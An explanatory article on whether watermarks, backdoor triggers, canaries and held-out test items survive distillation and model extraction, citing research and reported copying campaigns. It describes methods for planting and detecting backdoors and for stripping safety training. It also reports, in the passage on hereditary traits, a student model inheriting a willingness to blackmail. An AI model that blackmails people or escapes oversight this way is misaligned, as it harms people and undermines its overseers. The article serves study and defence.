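# Can hidden safety mechanisms survive model extraction and distillation?

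## What is hidden in a deployed model, and what does copying take from it?

Companies that sell access to a large language model usually keep its weights, the billions of numbers that produce its answers, on their own servers. Customers can only send text and get text back. But anyone who can ask the model enough questions can record its answers and train another model to imitate them. This training is called distillation, the original model is called the teacher, and the imitator is called the student. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Model extraction is a broader term for recovering a model's behaviour or weights through queries alone, and it includes distillation without the owner's consent. A copier is anyone who extracts or distils a model without that consent.

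Developers also hide mechanisms in and around their deployed models. These can help them recognise a model's text later, prove that a stolen model is theirs, or find out whether a model has trained on data it should not have seen. Copying can weaken these mechanisms in ways their designers did not always plan for.

### Four hidden mechanisms

An output watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that someone with a secret key can detect. Google adds one, SynthID-Text, to the output of its Gemini chatbot. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a separate procedure picks one. Watermarking uses the key to influence that choice, so the watermark comes from the picking procedure and not from the weights. Someone who stole the weights and wrote a new picking procedure would have a model without a watermark.

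A backdoor trigger is a secret input pattern that makes a model behave in a planted way, and training stores it in the model's weights. Adi, Baum, Cisse and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained image classifiers to give arbitrary, pre-chosen labels to a set of abstract pictures. The owner could later show the pictures to a suspect model and check whether it gave the same labels. Planting a trigger in a language model takes little data. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used 250 doctored documents to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The models then produced gibberish when the input contained the trigger phrase. In the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers were worried about sabotage by outsiders,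 but an owner can use the same method.

A trigger serves as a tripwire when normal use never sets it off, so that its activation alerts the owner. A tripwire can also be a decoy in the serving system, the software outside the model that passes requests to it and holds its standing instructions and logs. For example, those instructions might include a fake password. Anyone who tries to log in with it has read something not meant for them.

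A canary is a unique string that someone places in data so that its later appearance shows that the data was used. The files of BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests for language models, carry a long random identifier for this purpose. A canary starts out in a data file and gets into a model's weights only if the model trains on the file and memorises the string. The BIG-bench string is deliberately public so that developers can use it to filter out the files, but other canaries work only while they stay private.

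Held-out test items are evaluation questions kept unpublished so that no one can train a model on them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, is mostly public but has some private questions, which are used to check whether models do well on the public ones only because they have seen them. The private questions are stored separately from any model until someone runs the test. If the model can be reached only over the internet, running the test sends the questions to the provider's servers.

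### How copying works

A copier begins by choosing prompts that focus on whatever the student should become good at, since random text would waste queries. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives an example in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support every insight with complete reasoning. An ordinary customer might well send such a prompt, but according to the company, variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal a copier.

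The copier next collects the model's outputs. An answer is more useful when it comes with the reasoning behind it, because the student model can then imitate the procedure as well as the result. Providers typically obscure their models' full reasoning, so copiers try to elicit it with prompts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum describes how copiers assemble such outputs into a file of triplets, each with a prompt, an answer and a chain of reasoning.

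Last, the copier trains the student on the file, using the teacher's probabilities if the provider reveals them and the text alone if not. Let p(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some point in an answer, and q(v) the student's. A copier who can see the probabilities trains the student to minimize −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over the whole vocabulary, which is smallest when q equals p. A copier who sees only text knows just the token y that the teacher produced, and minimizes −log q(y) instead. Over many answers the two quantities have the same average, so training on text alone has the same target, but it is noisier and takes more queries.

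This equivalence can fail for watermarks. The text carries any bias that the sampling procedure added, but the provider may report the probabilities as they were before that step. A copier who trained on those probabilities would not copy the watermark at all.

Distillation began with full access to the model being copied. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) compressed their own large models into small ones. They trained the student on the teacher's probabilities because even the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but still far more likely to be mistaken for that than for a carrot, and this teaches the student which things the teacher treats as similar. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang, Juels and colleagues (2016) copied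 models from commercial services, including Amazon's, without that access. For the simplest kinds of model, they could use the returned probabilities to solve for the parameters exactly. Their attacks still worked when the probabilities were withheld, but needed more queries. People copying language models today mostly lack the probabilities too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies distilling their own models can use internal probabilities and activations, while unauthorised copiers often have only the outputs.

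Some copying doesn't use the teacher's wording. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric to guide another model's training. A student that learns only from grades isn't trained on the teacher's prose, so a pattern in word choice has no obvious way to reach it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a method at the other extreme, in which the copier trains a second model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, then trains the student until the second model can no longer do so. That would reward the student for picking up the teacher's style along with its abilities.

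Copiers also have different goals, which *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2020) divides into accuracy and fidelity. A copier who wants accuracy is trying to get a student that gives the right answers on some task, preferably without the teacher's mistakes. Fidelity means that the student agrees with the teacher even when the teacher is wrong, which a copier may want in order to study the teacher's weaknesses. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, where student and teacher agree on every possible input.

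To someone copying a model for accuracy, a planted behaviour is just another mistake. Fidelity does not guarantee that the copy has the behaviour either, because people measure fidelity on a sample of inputs. A student can agree with its teacher on 99% of ordinary questions and still respond normally to a secret phrase that triggers the planted behaviour in the teacher, because no ordinary question contains that phrase. Only functional equivalence includes the trigger by definition, and the commercial copying that has come to light has the much more modest aim of good performance in coding, tool use and reasoning.

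### What it means to survive

Whether a hidden mechanism survives copying is really four questions, and the answers can differ for the same mechanism.

Secrecy means that outsiders cannot discover the mechanism, and it depends on their access. Outsiders with black-box access see only the model's outputs, while those with white-box access also see the weights, so a mechanism hidden from the first group may be exposed to the second. Inheritance means that the student has the planted property, whether or not anyone checks. Readability means that the owner can find the property in the copy with the access that the copier allows. It comes in degrees, and a useful test has high detection power (the share of copied models it correctly flags) and a low false-positive rate (the share of innocent models it wrongly flags). Continued protection means that the mechanism still does the job it was built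 to do.

| | Secrecy | Inheritance | Readability by the owner | Continued protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output watermark | The copier cannot spot the pattern or work out the key | The student's own text carries a trace, called radioactivity | The key still gives a detection on the student's text | The trace supports a claim of copying, or marks the text as machine-written |
| Backdoor trigger or tripwire | Nobody else finds the phrase or the decoy | The student reacts to the phrase | The owner can query the student and see the reaction | The reaction supports a claim of ownership, or the alarm still reaches the owner |
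| Canary | A private string stays private | The student has memorised the string | The student completes the string, or finds it suspiciously probable | The string still shows whose data went into training |
| Held-out test item | The question stays unpublished | The student has learned the answer | The owner can tell a memorised answer from one worked out afresh | Scores still measure ability |

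The owner of a watermark wants the student model to inherit it, whereas a held-out exam question fails if the student inherits any knowledge of it. Even when a student inherits a watermark, the owner may not be able to read it. If the copier offers the student only through a product that rewrites its answers, the owner may have nothing to test, however strong the trace in the weights.

A copied model can also lose the original's safeguards while keeping its abilities. Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep those safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum writes that such models retain strong coding abilities but learn little or none of the safety training. Both claims are plausible, because someone who copies a model by asking it about programming collects few refusals to train on. Neither organisation published measurements with its claim.

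### Secret keys and secret methods

The secret in a security system can be its method or a key used with it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote on military ciphers, stated that a cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, so only the key has to stay secret. Kerckhoffs's principle has guided cryptography ever since because many people come to know a method, and choosing a new key after a leak is easier than inventing a new method.

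Watermarks can follow the principle. Google published the code of SynthID-Text in 2024 but kept its own keys secret, so a copier may know exactly how the scheme works and still lack the keys needed to detect the watermark as Google does. Triggers can follow it too. The methods for planting them are published, and the trigger phrase serves as the key, so it should be as hard to guess as one. A copier can try every common English word in some tens of thousands of queries, but eight tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 make 10⁴⁰ possible phrases. This protects the phrase only if guessing is the only way to find it.

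Kerckhoffs's principle fits held-out questions badly because the question itself is the secret. No separate key protects it, so after a leak someone has to write a new question. A provider who changes what suspected copiers receive, and relies on nobody noticing, is depending on a secret method, which is what Kerckhoffs warned against.

### The scale of copying

Most of the public evidence on the scale of copying comes from the US government and from companies that say their models were copied. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was a little under 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could produce. Resellers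 of access helped spread the requests across accounts. According to Anthropic, one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The evidence that Anthropic listed comes from its own records. The company matched IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata, and in Moonshot's case the metadata fitted the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Some industry partners had seen the same actors on their platforms. This is substantial evidence about who sent the requests, but outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and the published case includes no watermark or trigger detected in a student model's output.

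The reported numbers have since grown. Anthropic published another report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on September 10. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) gives that report's totals as nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, including 151 million linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba between May and July 2026.

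One practice alleged in the September accusations could mislead anyone testing for inherited marks. As 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts, mostly to Claude Opus, presented Claude's answers as its own service's, and kept some of the exchanges for training. While such a relay is running, a test of the suspect service is partly a test of the teacher. Any watermark or trigger in the teacher would appear intact in the relayed answers, whether or not a student had learned it.

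Two days before that report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development work. SecureWorld, in *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), observes that the agencies inferred the government's awareness and offered no direct evidence of it. Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek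 distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but those models came out in August and September 2025.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to the February accusations, as Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. In September, 林 notes, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. China's foreign ministry did respond, urging the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.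 Anthropic and the US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate but object to false accounts and broken terms of use. When US officials made claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, Shen (2026) wrote in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI report that copiers check the data they collect, using "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". If so, a provider has to assume that copiers are looking for hidden mechanisms. A quality check should catch answers that the provider has made worse on purpose. It is less clear that such a check would catch a watermark, since designers of watermarks try not to affect the quality of the text.

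The agencies nevertheless recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, to reduce what the copiers gain. The changes SecureWorld lists are shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, and variations in style. Providers would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes but not suspected copiers, who could move to another account if they knew. The agencies revealed the method by publishing the advice, so only the choice of accounts and the exact alterations can stay secret. SecureWorld points out that honest customers who send a great many requests also can't know whether they are getting the full answers.

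## Why does a copy inherit some hidden properties and not others?

A student learns from a file of the teacher's answers, so a property of the teacher can reach the student only by changing some of those answers. If a company trains its model to end every reply with a question, nearly every answer in the file ends that way, and the student picks up the habit. If the company trains the model to switch to French after a secret phrase, and no prompt in the file contains the phrase, the file may look just like one from an unmarked model. The coverage argument is that the more of the copier's queries a property affects, the more likely the student is to inherit it.

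In an idealised case, planting a trigger phrase changes the teacher's answers when the phrase is present and leaves the probability of every answer unchanged when it is absent. A copier who never sends the phrase then draws answers from the same distribution as someone copying an unmarked model, so no training method can learn the trigger from those answers. This is a problem for an owner who wants the trigger to stay secret and also to mark copies.

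### The odds of hitting a trigger by accident

Extraction prompts are very unlikely to contain a random three-token trigger by chance. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. If each prompt was 1,000 tokens long, the prompts contain about 16 billion places where the trigger could start. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token phrases, so the expected number of hits is about 0.0001. At the nearly 200 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September, it would be about 0.002. Shorter triggers are much less safe, since the 16 million prompts would contain a random two-token phrase about six times and a single random token about 320,000 times.

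Three unrelated tokens probably appear together even less often in real prompts than in random tokens, but a natural phrase or a topic could be far more common. A trigger found in one prompt in 10,000 would come up about 1,600 times, which could well be enough for the student to learn it. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a trigger, although their main experiment tested a model's original training rather than distillation.

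De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested the argument on six Llama 2 models with existing backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They trained a clean Llama 2 model on each teacher's output probabilities, which contain more information than text alone, using harmless prompts from the public Alpaca dataset. When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of 300 harmful requests, while the students complied with less than 6%. Without the trigger, the students still complied with 1% to 4%. The researchers attribute the backdoors' failure to transfer to the rarity of the trigger tokens, which appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. When they built triggers from individually common words, the backdoors survived distillation.

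### A broad property and a narrow one in the same experiment

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared a broad hidden property with a narrow one under the same conditions. The broad property was knowledge of a benchmark. They gave some teachers extra training on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and others on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The narrow property was a backdoor that made the teacher refuse any request containing a trigger. The teachers were two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, and each taught a fresh copy of itself and a smaller model from the same family.

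Every student trained on 3,000 examples, either lists of numbers or answers to general questions from the Dolly dataset. The student received either the teacher's text alone or the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each step. The table gives averages over the four students, and its last row covers the trigger that transferred best.

| | Before distillation | Text of number lists | Text of Dolly answers | Probabilities on number lists | Probabilities on Dolly answers |
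|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy | 26.3% | 29.4% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 72.7% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Refusals after the trigger | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |

Benchmark knowledge passed through text and the backdoor did not, as the coverage argument predicts, but the benchmark result is uneven. GPQA has 198 questions with four options each. The students started near the 25% expected from guessing, and number lists raised their scores by an average of about six questions. For the smallest student, Mansurov and colleagues ran a control with a teacher that had no benchmark training. Number lists from that teacher raised the student's GPQA score by 2.0 points, while lists from the benchmark-trained teacher raised it by 3.5 points. That is a difference of three questions, compared with ten for Dolly answers.

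The ARC result is stronger. The same student scored 56.3% after training on number lists from the ARC-trained teacher and 47.4% after training on lists from the control teacher, a gap of about 100 questions on a test of 1,172. The ARC-trained teacher had trained only on ARC questions outside the test, so the student probably gained some skill at that kind of question rather than memorising answers. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, but their teacher had no improvement to pass on, since it scored 89.4% before its extra training and 88.6% after. The researchers ran most settings only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

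The backdoor result is much clearer. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests containing a trigger. Across four triggers, students that learned from text refused an average of 1.7% of these requests, slightly less than the 2.2% refused by models that weren't distilled. Students that learned from probabilities refused 20.5% on average and 85.5% at most, even though they had seen no examples of the backdoor at work. Planting the trigger must have slightly shifted the teacher's probabilities even on ordinary prompts, so the idealised case doesn't quite hold in practice.

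The students trained on text saw only 3,000 examples, a small and noisy sample of the teacher's probabilities. A copier with millions of answers might recover some of what they missed, although most copiers would also be training a model less similar to the teacher.

### Why a copied model may lose its refusals

The coverage argument applies to safety training much as it does to backdoors. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests behaves normally until it receives one, and copiers have little reason to send one. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum claim that copies lose the original's safeguards, but neither gave measurements to support this.

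In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, an open medical model, and trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. The training took 16 hours on one processor and cost about $12 by their estimate. They then tested Meditron, the trained Llama and a Llama 3 without this training on 50 harmful medical prompts, on subjects such as self-harm and forged prescriptions. An automatic classifier judged 43 of the trained Llama's answers unsafe (86%), compared with 33 of Meditron's (66%) and 23 of the other Llama's (46%). On 5,000 machine-written harmful prompts, the rates were 65%, 49% and 48%, in the same order.

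These figures are hard to interpret as the share of safety training that copying removes. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 66% of harmful prompts, so it had little safety training to lose. Jahan and Sun also report that the teacher refused all but 14% of the prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 66%. The student was also a poor copy. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, its answers scored 0.42 against the teacher's, lower than the 0.50 that the untrained Llama 3 scored. The student's answers were closer to those of the untrained Llama 3, at 0.54.

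Distillation nearly doubled Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers and cut its refusals on the 50 harmful prompts from 22% to 6%. The student did not acquire the teacher's refusals, and it lost most of the few that Llama 3 already gave. Training on harmless medical answers from any source might have had the same effect, and an experiment with answers written by doctors would help show whether the teacher mattered.

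### Counting affected answers

Counting hits is simple for a secret phrase, which a prompt either contains or doesn't, but it can be badly misleading for other properties. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Conmy trained the American model Llama-3.2-3B on the Chinese model Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 20,000 general prompts. Qwen tends to deny well-documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 examples as sensitive to China, and Conmy removed them. Even so, the trained Llama denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, compared with about 1% before training and 44% for Qwen.

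Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar effect in the company's own models. Its researchers trained an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 10,000 general prompts. The student picked up two of the teacher's oddities, a reluctance to believe that the year was 2026 and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. It picked up neither when trained on other companies' models' answers to the same prompts. Removing the 7% of prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on the first oddity. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with answers from other models largely removed it.

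These results are consistent with the coverage argument if one counts every answer that would have been different without the property, which can be far more than the number that visibly show it. A teacher's evasiveness about China, for example, may belong to a wider tendency in how it treats politics or authority, and that tendency could affect thousands of answers that no filter for Chinese topics would flag. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content may be responsible. Google DeepMind's researchers think the blackmail came from a general tendency to role-play.

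Broad traits don't always pass to the copy, either. Conmy found that another teacher blackmailed in nearly every run of the same kind of test, while a Qwen student trained on its answers did so in at most 1% of runs. A developer who plants a narrow trigger also tries to avoid creating any wider habit, because normal use would expose it.

### Subliminal learning

The coverage argument has the most difficulty explaining how a copy inherits a property from answers that seem unable to carry it. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises experiments in which Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree and then had it produce lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists. When asked about its preferences, this student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared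 with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Computer code worked as well as numbers. A teacher trained to behave badly also passed on its bad behaviour, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666. The researchers call this transfer of traits subliminal learning.

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the possibility that hints about the traits got past the filters. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could not match them to traits better than chance.

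Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how such transfer is possible. Its logic is easiest to follow for a single small training step. Let the student start from weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For a given prompt, let J be the matrix describing how the model's output changes with its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step to shrink the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

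Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which is a square and so cannot be negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompt is about. This includes the part of Δ that has to do with owls.

The coverage argument also follows from the formula. If the trait leaves the teacher's output on a prompt unchanged, JΔ is zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt. Subliminal learning is possible because a preference for owls slightly shifts the numbers a model picks. A well-contained backdoor changes the output very little until someone uses its trigger, and the theorem guarantees only the direction in which the student moves, not how far. In the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, some students started from the same weights as their teacher, but the backdoor still did not transfer to them through text.

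The proof also requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, a different matrix replaces Jᵀ, and the overlap can be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly between copies of the same model, and later work mostly supports this. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reproduced the effect with animal preferences in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the numbers carried meaningful associations, such as nine for a cat's lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. The result suggests that the signal depends on accidental connections inside a particular model and doesn't transfer to a model with different ones.

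Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and the student learns the same shift. When the researchers replaced the student's shift with the original model's activity along that direction, more than half of the preference disappeared. If applying an animal's direction to the model by hand had no effect, the preference for that animal did not transfer. Unlike a constant shift, a backdoor should do nothing on almost every prompt, so this account also predicts that backdoors would transfer poorly.

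Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, and in 13% when it had no instructions, against a baseline of 9%. The team saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, although Hadley and Gultepe saw a great deal in that model.

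Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on two points. They obtained transfer while training all the weights, though in a model of 160 million parameters, which is much smaller than Qwen2.5-7B. They also obtained transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the trained students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different models often required training the student for so long that its general command of language suffered. Probabilities again worked better than text, and passed on a preference in 26 of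 30 pairings of different models.

Hidden properties can therefore pass from teacher to student even when the two start from different models, but the effect in text is usually slight. This is the case when a company trains its own base model on a competitor's answers. The risk of inheriting hidden properties is greater when teacher and student both derive from the same openly published model, which is common among smaller developers.

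### Recovering the weights themselves

Coverage would not matter if a copier could work out the teacher's exact weights, because the copy would then contain every trigger, including ones no one had ever set off.

Small networks can be copied almost exactly. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov attacked networks made of ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, and its slope changes where a unit switches on. By querying along lines through the input space, they located these changes and worked out the weights of the units that caused them, one layer at a time. They recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters using about three million queries. The copy matched the original on every possible input to within 2⁻²⁵, or about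 three parts in a hundred million. This is close to functional equivalence, which would preserve a hidden trigger.

One step in the method, finding the sign of each unit, took time that grew exponentially with the width of the network. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), Canales-Martínez and colleagues showed how to do this step in polynomial time, and demonstrated it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and over a million parameters.

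These methods don't work on large language models, for several reasons besides size. The attacks require changing inputs by tiny amounts and reading outputs to many decimal places, but a chatbot accepts whole tokens and returns sampled words. Language models also contain attention layers and smooth units, which don't leave sharp creases.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues recovered the last layer of commercial language models. This layer multiplies an internal list of d numbers by a large matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but because all the scores come from d numbers, the lists of scores fill only d dimensions. Someone who collects more than d of these lists can count the dimensions and reconstruct the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates. The researchers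 did this for two older OpenAI models, ada (d = 1,024) and babbage (d = 2,048), for under $20, and estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack relied on services that revealed probabilities and let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google restricted those features in response.

A trigger is unlikely to survive in the last layer alone. That layer applies the same multiplication to every prompt, so earlier layers have to detect the secret phrase. The attack did not recover those layers, and none of these attacks recovers them from a commercial language model.

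### Mechanisms outside the weights

Even a perfect copy of the weights would lack whatever the provider keeps elsewhere. An input classifier, for example, is a separate model that blocks dangerous requests before the main model answers. A student trained on the main model's answers has no such classifier unless the copier builds one. If the copier sends dangerous requests and keeps the replies, the student may learn to imitate the service's notice for blocked requests. But copiers would probably discard these notices along with other failed answers, because they have little use for them. The copy would also lack the provider's decoy passwords and the logs that record who tried them.

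Like a classifier, an output watermark can come from outside the model's weights, but it affects nearly every answer, so a student model trained on the text can pick up a trace of it. A classifier that blocks one request in 10,000 leaves almost no trace. Providers that rely more on such classifiers than on training the model to refuse can expect even an exact copy of the model's weights to be less safe than the original service.

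## Can a text watermark be detected in a model trained on the text?

Whether an owner can detect a text watermark in a student model depends on how the watermark works, how much watermarked text the student is trained on, and what the student's developer does afterwards. Most watermarks are either green-list schemes, which raise the probabilities of certain words, or distortion-free schemes, which leave the model's probabilities alone and replace only the random numbers used to choose words.

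### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known green-list scheme. Before each new token, the system feeds the previous token and a secret key into a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The system uses that output to divide the vocabulary into a new green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a new red list, which holds the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before turning the scores into probabilities.

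Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50% and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises to 88%. After "Barack", however, a model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red and every other token is green, that probability falls only to 99.3%. The watermark is therefore much weaker in predictable text than in places where several words would fit.

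To check a text, the holder of the key works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the key should use them at a rate of about γ. If G of the T tokens are green, the test computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds expectation. In one passage of 36 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected nine green tokens by chance and found 28, which has a probability of less than one in a trillion. In longer passages of 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average was about 160 green tokens instead of 100. The test caught 98.4% of these passages at a threshold that unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

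### Distortion-free schemes

In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way to watermark text without tilting the probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number r(v) between 0 and 1 for each possible next token v, and the system picks the token with the largest r(v)^(1/p(v)), where p(v) is the model's probability for v. Over random keys, it picks token v with probability exactly p(v). The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) for the tokens in the text. Each term averages 1 in unmarked text and 1.5 where the watermark chose between two equally likely tokens, so a long marked text has a noticeably high total.

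Google's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead. In effect, the system draws many candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score, which is 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Winners advance to further rounds, with new scores each time, until one token remains. When two different tokens meet, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, versus half the time for a token picked without the key. If the model is nearly certain of the next token, most pairs contain the same token twice, and the tournament leaves little or no pattern.

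A student can still learn a watermark of this kind. The probabilities are undistorted only on average over all possible keys, and a provider normally uses the same key for a long time. If that key favours "grey" after "cold and", it does so every time those words come up, and a student that sees them often enough can pick up the preference. This is much easier when the scheme's context length, the number of preceding tokens it uses, is short, because short contexts recur more often. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 one-token contexts, many of which recur constantly in a copier's file, but over 100 trillion three-token contexts, most of which never appear in it.

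### Claude's text watermark

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic announced it in August 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act, not to catch copiers, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the same reason. The Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, and in July Anthropic became one of about 190 signatories of an EU code of practice on how to do so. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit watermarking to one region.

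Anthropic can use its key to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped produce a text. It cannot tell whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and a negative result does not show that a person wrote it. Short passages give too little evidence, as do texts that Claude has only proofread. Other companies use different keys, so the test can't recognise their models' text. The watermark contains no information about the user, so finding it in a student model would not reveal which accounts had collected the answers.

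Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the current models and many earlier ones as covered. Text from six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Anthropic currently offers detection only to selected organisations, including regulators, news media and independent researchers.

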